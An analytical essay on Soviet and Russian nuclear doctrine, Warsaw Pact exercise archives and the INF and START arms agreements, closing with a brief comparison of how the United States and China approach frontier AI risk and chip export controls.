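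Soviet planners expected to lose up to half their tanks and to outrun their supplies. Optimists thought the first operation would take five to seven days and cover about 500 kilometres. That is 70 to 100 kilometres a day, well above the rate the General Staff had once expected even with nuclear support.

The plan also had the problem that the more the offensive succeeded, the sooner NATO would have to choose between defeat and using nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union responded with the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach all of Western Europe, and began deploying it in the late 1970s. General Gelii Batenin told Hines that the missile's accuracy, range and low vulnerability made a deep conventional offensive thinkable. If NATO used nuclear weapons first, the SS-20 could do more damage to Western Europe than NATO could do in return without calling on American strategic forces. Soviet planners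 hoped that this would deter NATO from using nuclear weapons during the first chaotic days. Tsygichko also said that the build-up of nuclear forces in Europe was largely meant to keep a war conventional.

The SS-20 was probably less carefully planned than these accounts suggest. Its designers built it from two stages of an ICBM that SALT II would have banned, so industry may have supplied the missile before strategists had a use for it. The SS-20 also had the opposite effect on NATO in peacetime. In December 1979, NATO ministers decided to deploy 572 new American missiles in Western Europe unless negotiations made them unnecessary. Heuser points out that NATO was also scrapping 1,400 older warheads in those years, so its total in Europe fell. But the new missiles could reach Soviet territory, and Soviet generals feared that NATO would use them in a surprise attack.

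By the spring of 1987, according to Batenin, the concepts, exercises and forces for the conventional strategy were in place. That December Gorbachev signed the treaty that eliminated the SS-20.

### The pledge of 1982

On 15 June 1982, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko read a message from Brezhnev to the United Nations General Assembly, promising that the Soviet Union would not be the first to use nuclear weapons. Western governments suspected that the promise was propaganda. NATO was preparing to deploy its new missiles, hundreds of thousands of Western Europeans were demonstrating against them, and the Soviet Union gave up little by making the promise because it expected to do better in a conventional war.

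The idea had serious support in the West too. That spring four prominent Americans, including McNamara and Gerard Smith, who had negotiated the ABM Treaty, urged NATO in *Foreign Affairs* to consider a similar promise and to strengthen its conventional forces enough to keep it. They thought that nobody could count on keeping a nuclear war limited, so a threat to start one was dangerous and hard to believe. Four West Germans replied in the next issue that without this threat, Moscow might think a conventional war was worth the risk. Such a war could destroy West Germany even if nobody used nuclear weapons. The two groups disagreed mainly about which was more likely to fail, the threat that prevented a conventional war or the effort to stop a war once it had turned nuclear.

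Soviet officers had received similar instructions years before Brezhnev's public promise. In January 1975, *Military Thought* stated that the armed forces were "guided by instructions" from the political leadership not to use nuclear weapons first. This is better evidence than a speech at the United Nations because foreigners were not supposed to read the journal. Gareev, who was responsible for training, said the forces were forbidden to rehearse starting a nuclear war. General Korobushin of the rocket forces said the standing procedure, if NATO troops were about to overrun Soviet nuclear weapons, was to destroy the weapons rather than fire them.

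However, the General Staff had not given up the option of striking before NATO. The academy lectures of 1973 to 1975 ruled out pre-emption against the United States but still allowed it within a theatre of war such as Europe. Hines concluded that Soviet planners expected NATO to turn to nuclear weapons when it faced defeat, and that they planned to detect its preparations and strike first. When the East German archives opened, the central question became whether this was compatible with the Soviet promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

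### The East German archives

The East German army destroyed many of its secret files before German reunification in 1990, but some 25,000 documents survived. The West German Defence Ministry studied them and published its findings in 1992. The Cold War International History Project (1992) printed the ministry's report in English.

The ministry described the Warsaw Pact's plans as clearly offensive. In Soyuz-83, an exercise held a year after Brezhnev's promise, four fronts were to reach the French border by day 13 or 15. Two more would then enter France and reach the Spanish border by day 30 or 35. The ministry reported that many exercises included nuclear weapons, either in a surprise first strike or in reply to one. Marshal Viktor Kulikov, the Pact's commander, said at Soyuz-83 that planners had to take into account "the entire arsenal of weapons of mass destruction".

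Beatrice Heuser, a historian of strategy, examined the same archive and agreed about the offensive. Her *Warsaw Pact Military Doctrines in the 70s and 80s* (1993) found that the Pact's exercises had long aimed to reach the Channel within days, and that defensive planning came in only gradually under Gorbachev. But she disagreed about nuclear weapons, finding that in the exercises she studied NATO was always the first to prepare a nuclear strike and the Pact fired only after seeing the preparations. Hines accepted this reading and thought the ministry had confused a first strike with pre-emption. IDA, an American defence research institute, similarly found that Soviet exercises were always scripted so that NATO had already decided to use nuclear weapons and was carrying out its strike. Western observers of the exercises saw Soviet forces firing first and concluded that Moscow would use nuclear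 weapons early and often.

An exercise scenario in which the enemy always starts the conflict is weak evidence of what its planners believed. The German ministry showed that East German planners invented NATO forces to make an attack on Berlin look feasible, once adding 17 French divisions. The planners also largely ignored their own intelligence service, which had reported after NATO's 1973 WINTEX exercise that NATO might hold back nuclear weapons until Warsaw Pact troops had advanced 100 kilometres.

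Yet secret speeches by Soviet commanders suggest that their fear was real. In September 1982, three months after the no-first-use promise, Marshal Ogarkov, Chief of the General Staff, told the Pact's other chiefs of staff that the situation resembled the years before the Second World War. He reminded them that many people had refused to believe the warnings in 1941. Heuser regards the memory of 1941 as a strong influence on how these men interpreted NATO. That is good evidence that culture shaped their fear of a surprise attack, because NATO planned none. They also expected NATO to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing, but this needs no cultural explanation, because NATO regularly rehearsed doing so.

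Heuser is more persuasive about Soviet intentions, but her reading doesn't mean the Pact would have kept its promise. If Soviet missiles explode while NATO is still preparing its own, the Soviet Union has used nuclear weapons first, even if it was right about what NATO was going to do. Moscow could also have been wrong, because NATO would have moved warheads out of storage as a precaution, and that might have looked the same as preparing to fire.

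The promise may still have affected Soviet training. The German ministry found no operational plans for nuclear use in the surviving exercise documents from 1982 to 1987. The gap could be due to lost files, but it fits Gareev's account of a ban. However, the plans reappeared in 1988, a year after the Pact had renewed the promise. Streletz (1987), in *Letter, Fritz Streletz to Comrade Erich Honecker*, told the East German leader that under the new doctrine of May 1987 the alliance would never use nuclear weapons first. In an exercise planned for 1989, East German officers were still working out how to devastate border areas of Schleswig-Holstein with 76 nuclear weapons.

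Evidence found later has not settled the argument. According to the Washington Examiner's *Combing the Cold War Archives*, Hans Rühle, a senior German defence official, and his son Michael, who worked at NATO, concluded from Czech documents that the Pact had planned a massive surprise nuclear attack. But the Czechoslovak war plan that the Cold War International History Project published dates from 1964, when Soviet officers expected a major war to be nuclear almost from the start, so it is little evidence of plans in the 1980s. The German ministry admitted that it had found nothing on how political leaders would have decided to use nuclear weapons. Only the Russian archives could show Moscow's real plans, which former East German officials said it never shared with its allies.

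### Russian doctrine after 1991

In April 1985 the Warsaw Pact's leaders renewed the alliance for another 30 years, but it disbanded six years later, as Kramer recounts in *The Fate of the Soviet Bloc's Military Alliance*. Russia lost its allies, its bases in Central Europe and much of its army. The United States had also shown in the 1991 Gulf War what precision weapons could do to an army with Soviet equipment. Moscow, which had once planned to reach the Rhine in a week, now had to consider how to defend Kaliningrad.

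Russia's published conditions for using nuclear weapons have changed several times since then.

| Date | What Russia announced |
|---|---|
| November 1993 | It dropped the Soviet promise of no first use. It would not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, except those allied with a nuclear state or joining one in an attack. |
| April 2000 | It might use them against large-scale conventional aggression in situations critical to national security. |
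| February 2010 and December 2014 | It might use them against conventional aggression that threatened the existence of the state. |
| June 2020 | It kept that condition and added others, including reliable warning of a ballistic missile attack and an attack on sites needed for nuclear retaliation. |
| November 2024 | It might use them against conventional aggression that posed a critical threat to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. |

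Russian officers also took up the idea of limited nuclear use. In June 1999, shortly after NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, Russian forces used the Zapad-99 exercise to practise defending Kaliningrad against a NATO attack. When the conventional defence failed, bombers simulated a few nuclear strikes. That year three officers proposed in *Military Thought* that Russia could use nuclear weapons to make an enemy stop fighting. They proposed starting with demonstrations and taking more destructive steps if the enemy persisted. Their proposal was close to what Kissinger and Schlesinger had wanted in 1974, and to what NATO called deliberate escalation.

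Specialists disagree about how far the idea became policy. American officials called it "escalate to de-escalate", and the Trump administration cited it in 2018 when it ordered a low-yield warhead for American submarines. Sceptics such as the political scientist Olga Oliker replied that Russia's published doctrine had become more restrictive in 2010, and that Western analysts were making too much of a few articles and exercises. Secret documents may matter more than the published doctrine. In February 2024 the *Financial Times* reported on leaked Russian military files from 2008 to 2014 whose thresholds for nuclear use were lower than the public ones. One such threshold was the loss of a fifth of Russia's strategic missile submarines.

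The 2024 revision changed more than the wording about threats. *The Illusion of Convergence* (Bachg and Kroth, 2025) notes that Russia would now treat aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack. This plainly referred to Ukraine and its Western suppliers. Putin signed the revision on 19 November 2024, days after Washington allowed Ukraine to fire American missiles into Russia.

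The 2024 wording has been a poor guide to what Russia does. When Putin signed it, Ukrainian troops were holding part of Russia's Kursk region. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers that could carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond to either with a nuclear strike. The text was still in force at the start of 2026. The end of New START did not affect the shorter-range weapons that Russia would be most likely to use in a European war, because the treaty had never limited them.

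### How well the balance of forces explains the change

Moscow promised not to use nuclear weapons first while it had the stronger armies in Europe. It withdrew the promise within about two years of losing that advantage, and adopted the reasoning NATO had used when its own armies were weaker. Soviet officers had long doubted that a nuclear war could stay limited, and Snyder had treated such habits of thought as deep-rooted. Yet before the end of the 1990s, some of those officers' successors were proposing limited strikes as a way to end a war. Since the belief changed so quickly once it became inconvenient, either it was not very deep or it was never the reason for the policy.

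The conventional balance explains Soviet policy less well in the 1980s. Bluth, a specialist on Soviet military policy, found that Soviet military leaders thought the balance was already shifting towards the West. If the balance determined policy, the promise not to use nuclear weapons first should have weakened then, yet the Warsaw Pact renewed it in 1987. Gorbachev's foreign policy better explains the renewal. Domestic politics may also have affected the date of the withdrawal. President Boris Yeltsin approved the 1993 doctrine a month after the army had shelled the parliament building for him, when he could refuse the generals little. But his debt to them does not explain why they wanted to withdraw the promise.

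The conventional balance explains NATO's policy less well than Moscow's. Once NATO had the stronger conventional forces, it had good reason to match Brezhnev's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, but it never did. It called nuclear weapons a last resort in 1990, and the United States cut its nuclear weapons in Europe from several thousand to roughly a hundred. The Obama and Biden administrations both considered narrower policies but kept the option of first use, partly because allies objected to giving it up. NATO's nuclear forces therefore changed as the balance would suggest, but its declared policy has stayed much the same for over thirty years, which is too long to be a delayed response. Alliance politics probably explains this better than culture does, since the governments that object are those that feel most exposed.

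### What Adamsky thinks is distinctively Russian

Dima Adamsky, an Israeli scholar of Russian strategy, does not dispute that weakness made Russia rely more on nuclear weapons. In *The Russian Way of Deterrence* (2023), he argues that Russians mean something broader by deterrence than Americans do. Besides preventing an attack, their term covers pressing an opponent to change course and using limited force during a war to control how it develops. Russian strategists combine nuclear threats with conventional strikes and information campaigns in one continuous effort. Adamsky traces this to lasting features of Russian strategic culture, including a preference for treating a conflict as a whole. Bachg and Kroth quote his complaint that Western scholars "often presume that strategic theory is universal".

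Russia's conduct over Ukraine fits this description fairly well. It put its nuclear forces on a special alert in February 2022, announced in 2023 that it was moving nuclear weapons to Belarus, rehearsed their use in 2024, and revised its doctrine that November. Two days after the revision, it fired a new intermediate-range missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Much of the purpose of these steps was to make Western governments hesitate over each new weapon they sent, which a Western analyst looking only for the threshold for a nuclear strike would have missed.

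But NATO's deliberate escalation was also meant to influence an enemy during a war, and American presidents have used nuclear alerts and deployments as signals, so the difference may be one of degree. Adamsky himself argued in 2014 that Russia's doctrine, theory and forces for regional nuclear war did not fit together, which is hard to reconcile with one set of beliefs guiding them all. His account is most useful for predicting how Russia will make threats, while the balance of forces is a better guide to how much it will depend on nuclear threats. Desch similarly limited culture to explaining choices among the options that a state's circumstances allow.

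### Similar arsenals and different behaviour

Bachg, a staff officer at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, and Kroth, a researcher at Berkeley, apply a similar argument to China. They estimate that Russia has 4,309 nuclear weapons and China about 600, and cite forecasts of 750 to 1,500 Chinese warheads by 2035. They warn that as the gap narrows, NATO may expect China to behave like the Soviet Union, the nuclear opponent it knows best. Bachg and Kroth think this would be a mistake because the two countries differ in history, geography, politics and command arrangements.

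Most of these differences are not strategic culture, if that means beliefs about force. European Russia has no clear geographic barrier to invasion, while oceans or thinly populated regions separate China from its main nuclear rivals. Russian design bureaus compete, and the Communist Party controls Chinese weapons development more tightly. In Russia the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a nuclear briefcase, which the article suggests might allow faster decisions and more delegation in a crisis. The point about geography is compatible with structural convergence, and the points about weapons development and briefcases concern domestic politics.

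The article also takes Soviet doctrine more literally than the evidence allows. It says that Soviet planners wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, ideally on someone else's territory, and that they saw parity as stabilising. But the officers Hines interviewed doubted that anyone could win and thought parity was unsafe.

China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first is the best support for the article's warning. China made this promise in 1964, when it tested its first bomb, and has kept it ever since, although for most of that time its conventional forces were much weaker than America's. NATO in the 1960s and Russia in the 1990s responded to conventional weakness by threatening first use. China may have chosen not to partly because its arsenal was small, since a country with a few vulnerable missiles would risk its own destruction by firing first. That reason will become weaker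 as the arsenal grows. If China still keeps the promise, the balance of forces alone will be a poor explanation. Bachg and Kroth expect Chinese behaviour to remain distinct from Russia's, but acknowledge that nobody can be sure the promise would hold in a serious conflict, and that Chinese planners may already be rethinking what their nuclear weapons are for.

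## The arms agreements of 1987 to 1991

Soviet planners had valued the SS-20 because it might deter NATO from using nuclear weapons first. In December 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy all 654 of the missiles and to let American inspectors watch. Less than four years later he signed a second treaty, which halved the Soviet force of heavy ICBMs. Each side could still destroy the other throughout this period, so the agreements are hard to explain by the nuclear balance. Their speed is at least as hard to reconcile with the view that Soviet habits took generations to change.

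### The Geneva statement and reasonable sufficiency

Gorbachev became general secretary of the Communist Party in March 1985 and met Ronald Reagan in Geneva that November. In their joint statement, published by the Reagan Library (1985), they agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Neither man conceded much by this, since Reagan had said the same thing in 1984 and Brezhnev had called nuclear war unwinnable before that. Their promise not to seek military superiority was a bigger change for Moscow. General Danilevich and others told Hines that the Soviet Union had been seeking superiority for years. The two leaders also endorsed the principle of halving their nuclear arms.

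The Supreme Soviet, the Soviet legislature, then endorsed the view that in a nuclear war "there can be no winners", according to a translation in DTIC, the Pentagon's technical archive. This mattered within the Soviet Union because its officers had long had to profess the opposite. But the statement was declaratory policy, and the US and Soviet governments went on planning for nuclear war. In June 2021, eight months before Russia invaded Ukraine, Presidents Biden and Putin reaffirmed the statement, as the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, notes.

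In February 1986 Gorbachev told a party congress that countries should limit their forces to "reasonable sufficiency", meaning enough for defence and no more. For nuclear weapons, that meant being able to retaliate after a first strike, which takes far fewer weapons than matching the American arsenal. For armies, it meant being able to stop an invasion but not to launch one. Civilian reformers concluded that the Soviet Union could safely cut more than its rival. Many officers accepted the phrase but argued that Western forces determined what was sufficient, so they still favoured parity.

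The phrase settled little until Gorbachev acted on it. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million troops, and he asked for nothing in return. The cuts included 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks in Eastern Europe. Von Hippel thinks this laid the foundation for the 1990 treaty that reduced the Warsaw Pact's main conventional weapons in Europe to NATO's level.

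### The INF Treaty

Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all land-based missiles, nuclear and conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 1981 Reagan had offered to cancel the planned American deployment in Europe if Moscow scrapped its SS-20s and older missiles of similar range. Soviet negotiators refused. They wanted British and French missiles to count on the Western side, and they walked out of the talks in November 1983 as the first American missiles arrived. Four years later Gorbachev accepted Reagan's terms and also gave up shorter-range missiles, of which the Soviet Union had far more.

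| Missiles destroyed by 1991 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate range (1,000 to 5,500 km) | 677 | 889 |
| Shorter range (500 to 1,000 km) | 169 | 957 |
| Total | 846 | 1,846 |

A history of the American inspection agency on the Federation of American Scientists website gives the same totals. According to figures in the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, about half of the missiles on each side were in storage or otherwise not deployed.

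The treaty was militarily modest. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit*, the missiles carried 1,939 warheads. This was a few percent of the two stockpiles, and the two sides did not have to destroy the warheads. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, recall an American official explaining in 1988 that checking the destruction of warheads would be too intrusive.

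The inspections broke more sharply with the past. In 1963 Moscow had refused to allow up to five inspections a year of suspicious earth tremors, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gives this as the reason that year's test ban left out underground tests. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors did the following:

- They checked the other side's declared numbers at its bases.
- They watched the destruction of the missiles and confirmed that the bases had closed.
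- They could make a limited number of visits at short notice.
- They kept a permanent watch on one missile plant in each country.

The Americans chose to inspect a plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, under the INF Treaty. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* explains that the plant made both the banned SS-20 and the SS-25, a legal ICBM that was also carried by truck and was just large enough to hide an SS-20. Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah.

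### START I

Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on the outline of a Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) by the end of 1987, but the details took until 31 July 1991, when George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed it, five months before the Soviet Union dissolved. START I limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, with no more than 4,900 on ballistic missiles. It also allowed only 154 heavy ICBMs, with 1,540 warheads. The Soviet Union had 308 such missiles, all SS-18s, and the United States had none.

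The SS-18 caused much of the American alarm about a window of vulnerability. The treaty allowed 154 SS-18s, which together could deliver less than three-quarters of the 2,100 warheads in that scenario.

The treaty came into force in December 1994 and gave the two sides seven years to finish.

| Counted under the treaty | Limit | United States, 1990 | United States, 2001 | Soviet Union, 1990 | Russia, 2001 |
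|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles and bombers | 1,600 | 2,246 | 1,238 | 2,500 | 1,136 |
| Warheads | 6,000 | 10,563 | 5,949 | 10,271 | 5,518 |

The United States removed 1,008 missiles and bombers, while the Soviet Union and its successors removed 1,364. Their warhead cuts were closer, at 4,614 and 4,753. Actual warhead numbers stayed somewhat higher than the table shows, because the treaty counted a bomber without cruise missiles as carrying one warhead, however many bombs it held. This rule favoured the United States, which relied more on bombers. Russia might have retired many of its missiles in the 1990s anyway, since it could not afford to replace them.

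### Who gave way

| Issue | Soviet position in the early 1980s | American position in the early 1980s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | No inspectors at Soviet military sites | Extensive inspection | Moscow accepted inspectors, and Washington then narrowed its demands |
| Unequal cuts | Equal limits that counted British and French missiles | No SS-20s and far fewer heavy ICBMs | Moscow destroyed 1,000 more INF missiles and halved its heavy ICBMs |
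| Missile defence | No deep cuts without limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) | No new limits on SDI | Moscow dropped the condition for INF in 1987 and for START in 1989 |

The United States presented its inspection plan in March 1987, and by July Soviet negotiators had accepted much of it in principle, according to another history on the Federation of American Scientists website. Washington then dropped its demand to inspect almost any suspicious site at short notice, partly because American agencies and arms companies did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right.

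The two sides even swapped roles on verification when Moscow sought to limit nuclear cruise missiles on ships. American negotiators said that nobody could tell these missiles from conventional ones without intrusive checks. In July 1989 Soviet physicists flew a neutron detector past a cruiser in the Black Sea and detected a nuclear warhead from 70 metres away. The United States still refused a verified limit, and each side only promised to deploy no more than 880 of the missiles.

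The West made smaller concessions on unequal cuts. Washington gave up its proposal to ban mobile ICBMs. West Germany agreed to scrap 72 missiles that Soviet negotiators had tried to bring into the INF Treaty.

The Reykjavik summit of October 1986 failed over missile defence. Gorbachev had offered very deep cuts if Reagan would confine SDI to the laboratory. Gorbachev dropped this condition for an INF treaty in February 1987, and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, dropped it for START in September 1989, though Moscow reserved the right to leave START if Washington broke the ABM Treaty. The White House had conceded nothing, but Congress had already partly met Gorbachev's demand by holding SDI to research and rejecting Reagan's looser reading of the ABM Treaty.

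### The case for economic decline

Moscow gave up more on all three points. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, argue that the main reason was economic. In the decade before Gorbachev took power, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one. Britain had rethought its foreign policy before the First World War when its growth lagged Germany's by slightly less than that. The Soviet Union was in a worse position than Britain, because its economy had started far behind its rival's and the other advanced economies were allied with the United States.

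Defence took 15 to 20 percent of Soviet output, at least four times the American share. The technology gap was also growing. In 1987 the Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers and the United States made 8.7 million. In the industries that mattered most for new weapons, Western companies were increasingly sharing research and spreading production across borders, and Soviet enterprises could not join them.

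Brooks and Wohlforth also show that Soviet leaders knew they were in trouble. Brezhnev and his two successors had already held down the growth of military spending. A week before Reykjavik, Gorbachev warned the Politburo about another round of the arms race, saying "we are already at the limit of our capabilities". At first he hoped faster growth would solve the problem. He planned higher military spending for 1986 to 1990 and escalated the war in Afghanistan. Growth did not recover, and the budget deficit rose from 2.4 percent of output in 1986 to 8.8 percent in 1988. In their account, his foreign policy became radical only after this. Wohlforth argues elsewhere that standard realist theory would have predicted the change, because appeasing the stronger power is the best response to decline when there are only two great powers.

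Brooks and Wohlforth's economic argument fits the troop cuts of December 1988 very well but the INF Treaty less well. Gorbachev dropped the link to SDI in February 1987 and signed the treaty that December, before the point at which they say the economy forced a radical turn. Scrapping missiles already built could not have saved much money. The economy can hardly explain why he rejected an agreement because of SDI in October 1986 but stopped insisting on that link four months later.

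Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, found from Soviet documents that Moscow took SDI seriously, but that the program was not decisive in advancing the arms talks. Some Americans, by contrast, credit SDI with forcing the Soviet Union to negotiate.

### Whether decline dictated the response

Robert English, a historian of Gorbachev's advisers, thinks that Brooks and Wohlforth leave out the people who made the choice. In *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* (2002), he accepts that economic decline was necessary for the Soviet reforms but denies that it was enough. He argues that much of the old leadership would have carried on indefinitely without major reform. The "new thinkers" around Gorbachev acted partly from ideals, and hard-liners tried to delay arms control.

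In *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2002) replied that they had called retreat the most likely response, not an inevitable one. Their best evidence concerns the hard-liners, who saw the same decline as the reformers did but never produced a general alternative, though Wohlforth had once expected the archives to reveal one. Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister who joined the failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991, later said there had been no alternative to cutting back.

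English offered one possible alternative. General Gareev recalled that he and Marshal Ogarkov had wanted to abandon costly clients in the Third World, stay out of Afghanistan and stop trying to match every American weapon. Brooks and Wohlforth point out that the two officers also wanted a smaller army and fewer troops in Eastern Europe, so their plan was a form of retreat. The plan also called for heavy spending on microelectronics, which the economy probably could not have supported.

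Brooks and Wohlforth are right about that, but Gareev's plan also supports English's argument. None of the savings Gareev described required a treaty, let alone American inspectors at Votkinsk. Hard-liners could agree that the country had to spend less and still reject the agreements Gorbachev signed. The clearest example is the Oka, a new army missile that Gorbachev agreed to destroy even though Soviet officers gave its range as 400 kilometres, below the range covered by the INF Treaty. Brooks and Wohlforth acknowledge that explaining this decision is different from explaining the general retreat.

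By the late 1980s, economic decline had made some Soviet retrenchment very likely, but it did not determine the terms or much of the timing. Suri's survey *Explaining the End of the Cold War* similarly argues that change on this scale needs both favourable circumstances and personal will.

### What Soviet scientists influenced

Some of Gorbachev's ideas came from scientists. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, travelled to Britain with him in December 1984 and became a close adviser. Velikhov also led a committee that worked with American scientists on arms control. His deputies included the physicist Roald Sagdeev and Andrei Kokoshin, an engineer who had become a military theorist.

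Their influence on the response to SDI is fairly clear. Soviet designers had plans for a rival programme, and in 1985 Velikhov urged Gorbachev not to pursue it, according to Physics Today's *How Gorbachev and Velikhov slowed the nuclear arms race* (2009). That September Gorbachev publicly called missile defence "sheer fantasy", and over the next two years his government phased out most of the programmes he had inherited. Phasing them out saved money, so it also supports Brooks and Wohlforth's argument.

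The scientists' work on nuclear testing is harder to explain by cost. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. Reagan's officials refused, arguing in part that nobody could verify a halt. Velikhov then arranged for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to set up seismic stations around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Many Politburo members disliked the idea. Gorbachev asked Velikhov whether to go ahead, and Velikhov, as he later told von Hippel, replied that the Americans were already there. They had arrived in July 1986, a year before Soviet negotiators accepted inspection of INF sites.

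In 1987 Velikhov arranged for American congressmen to visit a huge radar station near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, which the US government said violated the ABM Treaty. The visitors concluded that it was an early-warning radar and unsuitable for directing interceptors. But its inland location still broke the treaty. In 1989 Shevardnadze admitted the violation, and the Soviet government began dismantling the station.

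Kokoshin took up a Western European idea called non-offensive defence, which meant arranging armies so that they could resist an invasion but not easily start one. In October 1987, at Kokoshin's urging, von Hippel and three European specialists recommended the idea in a letter to Gorbachev, who replied that their proposals were close to his own thinking. In September 1988, an American group suggested that Gorbachev start by withdrawing 1,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. That December, he announced that he would withdraw 5,000.

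Most of this evidence comes from participants, who had reason to remember their own roles as large. Von Hippel acknowledges that he knew at the time that Soviet reformers were using him to show foreign support for proposals they already favoured. The evidence of influence is weakest in Kokoshin's case, because Gorbachev by then had pressing economic reasons to cut his army. It is strongest for the test site, because Politburo members objected and the decision brought no obvious savings.

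### The speed of the change and the long wait before it

Of all Soviet practices, secrecy about military sites looked most like strategic culture. It was older than nuclear weapons, and several generations of officers had learned it. Yet American seismologists were working beside the main test site 16 months after Gorbachev took power, and within another two years American inspectors were living in Votkinsk. The change took about three years, and by Gray's standard culture changes much more slowly than that.

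A defender of the cultural explanation could answer that the culture survived in the General Staff and that Gorbachev overrode it. Good evidence supports this. Arbatov writes that Soviet officers gave up silo-destroying missiles grudgingly, on political orders. He also writes that Soviet war plans did not change even after a joint declaration in June 1990 on removing the incentives for a first strike.

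This defence saves the theory but makes it less useful, because the theory can then predict what officers wanted but not what their government did. Snyder had counted central control among the sources of Soviet strategic culture, and in the 1980s that control let Gorbachev overrule the officers who had preserved the rest of the culture.

The delay before 1985 is a problem for structural convergence. The two sides had been at rough parity since the early 1970s. Even if plans and forces needed ten years to adjust, deep cuts should have come by about 1982. Instead, the talks were failing, and they collapsed in 1983. Brooks and Wohlforth acknowledge that little about nuclear weapons changed in the 1980s. They say only that the arsenal gave Soviet leaders a margin of safety that made it easier to retreat.

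Brooks and Wohlforth's economic explanation accounts for the delay better. Soviet growth worsened in the mid-1970s, the Politburo was worrying about it by the early 1980s, and policy changed between 1986 and 1988, which is a reasonable lag. But theirs is a different structural theory from convergence, which predicts that two rivals under similar pressures will become alike. Brooks and Wohlforth predict that the weaker rival will give way, and the negotiating record fits that prediction much better.

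Domestic politics explains the rest of the delay. Richter (1992), in *Perpetuating the Cold War*, lists earlier leaders who tried and failed to soften the rivalry, including Georgy Malenkov and Nikita Khrushchev in Moscow and John Kennedy in Washington. Armies, ministries and politicians on both sides had come to depend on the image of an aggressive enemy, and hard-liners in each country kept giving those in the other evidence for that image. A leader who wanted to change course needed a counterpart who wanted to do so at the same time. Even Waltz, whom Richter quotes, thought the explanation for the buildup of unneeded weapons "can be found only within the United States and the Soviet Union".

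By 1985 politics had changed in both countries. Reagan had come to office planning more than 10,000 accurate warheads for use against Soviet forces, and in June 1982 about a million people had marched in New York against the arms race. In Moscow, Brezhnev, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko had died within 28 months, and their deaths explain the timing of the Soviet change better than economic growth rates do. If Chernenko had lived until 1990, economic pressure would still have grown and probably forced him to cut military spending, but he seems much less likely to have let American inspectors live in Votkinsk.

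## How the United States and China have approached AI risk

The United States and China have competed over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, for about four years. By comparison, the United States and the Soviet Union had been nuclear rivals for about four decades before they let inspectors live beside each other's missile plants. The US and Chinese governments have already written a good deal about the dangers of AI, and in 2026 they resumed talks about them. Most of this record is declaratory policy, which was a poor guide to Soviet war plans, so it needs to be checked against what each government has required companies to do.

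### Predictions for two AI rivals

If culture best explains AI policy, each government should treat AI much as it treated earlier technologies. The Chinese Communist Party has long controlled what people can publish and insisted on its own command of the army. The US government has usually left invention to private companies and stepped in when an enemy might benefit. These habits should appear in AI policy and persist even when a new president takes office or models become more powerful. Strategic culture in the strict sense covers only beliefs about the use of force, so it applies more to military AI than to chatbots.

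A model that can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid is dangerous in both the United States and China. If structural convergence holds, both governments can therefore be expected to test such models before release, name the same risks, keep people in charge of nuclear weapons and find ways to warn each other of accidents. Competition can also make both governments careless in the same way, because each fears that caution will help the other.

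Whether a country is ahead or behind in AI should also affect which rules it supports. The side that is behind gains from rules that slow the leader and loses from rules that preserve the gap, while the leader has the opposite interests. Chinese views of AI rules might therefore change if China took the lead, as Soviet views of missile defence did when American technology improved.

| Test | Strategic culture | Structural convergence | Domestic politics |
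|---|---|---|---|
| Do the two governments treat a danger they share differently? | Yes, along lines visible before AI | Little, once both have comparable models | Yes, where their institutions differ |
| What changes policy? | Almost nothing within a few years | More capable models, or a change in who leads | A new president, a ministry or a company's lobbying |
| Do statements and enforcement agree? | Mostly | Enforcement follows the danger, and words may trail | Often not |

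### Short of chips, close behind in models

American controls on selling advanced chips to China began in 2020, and the Biden administration expanded them four times, according to Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025). In November 2026 the best chip Chinese companies could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200. That month the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres, where they had been renting computing power. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was defending the controls, so he had a reason to stress the gap.

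The gap in models is much smaller. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale, a far shorter lag than the Soviet Union's in nuclear weapons. If AI worked like nuclear weapons, two rivals this close should already face much the same choices.

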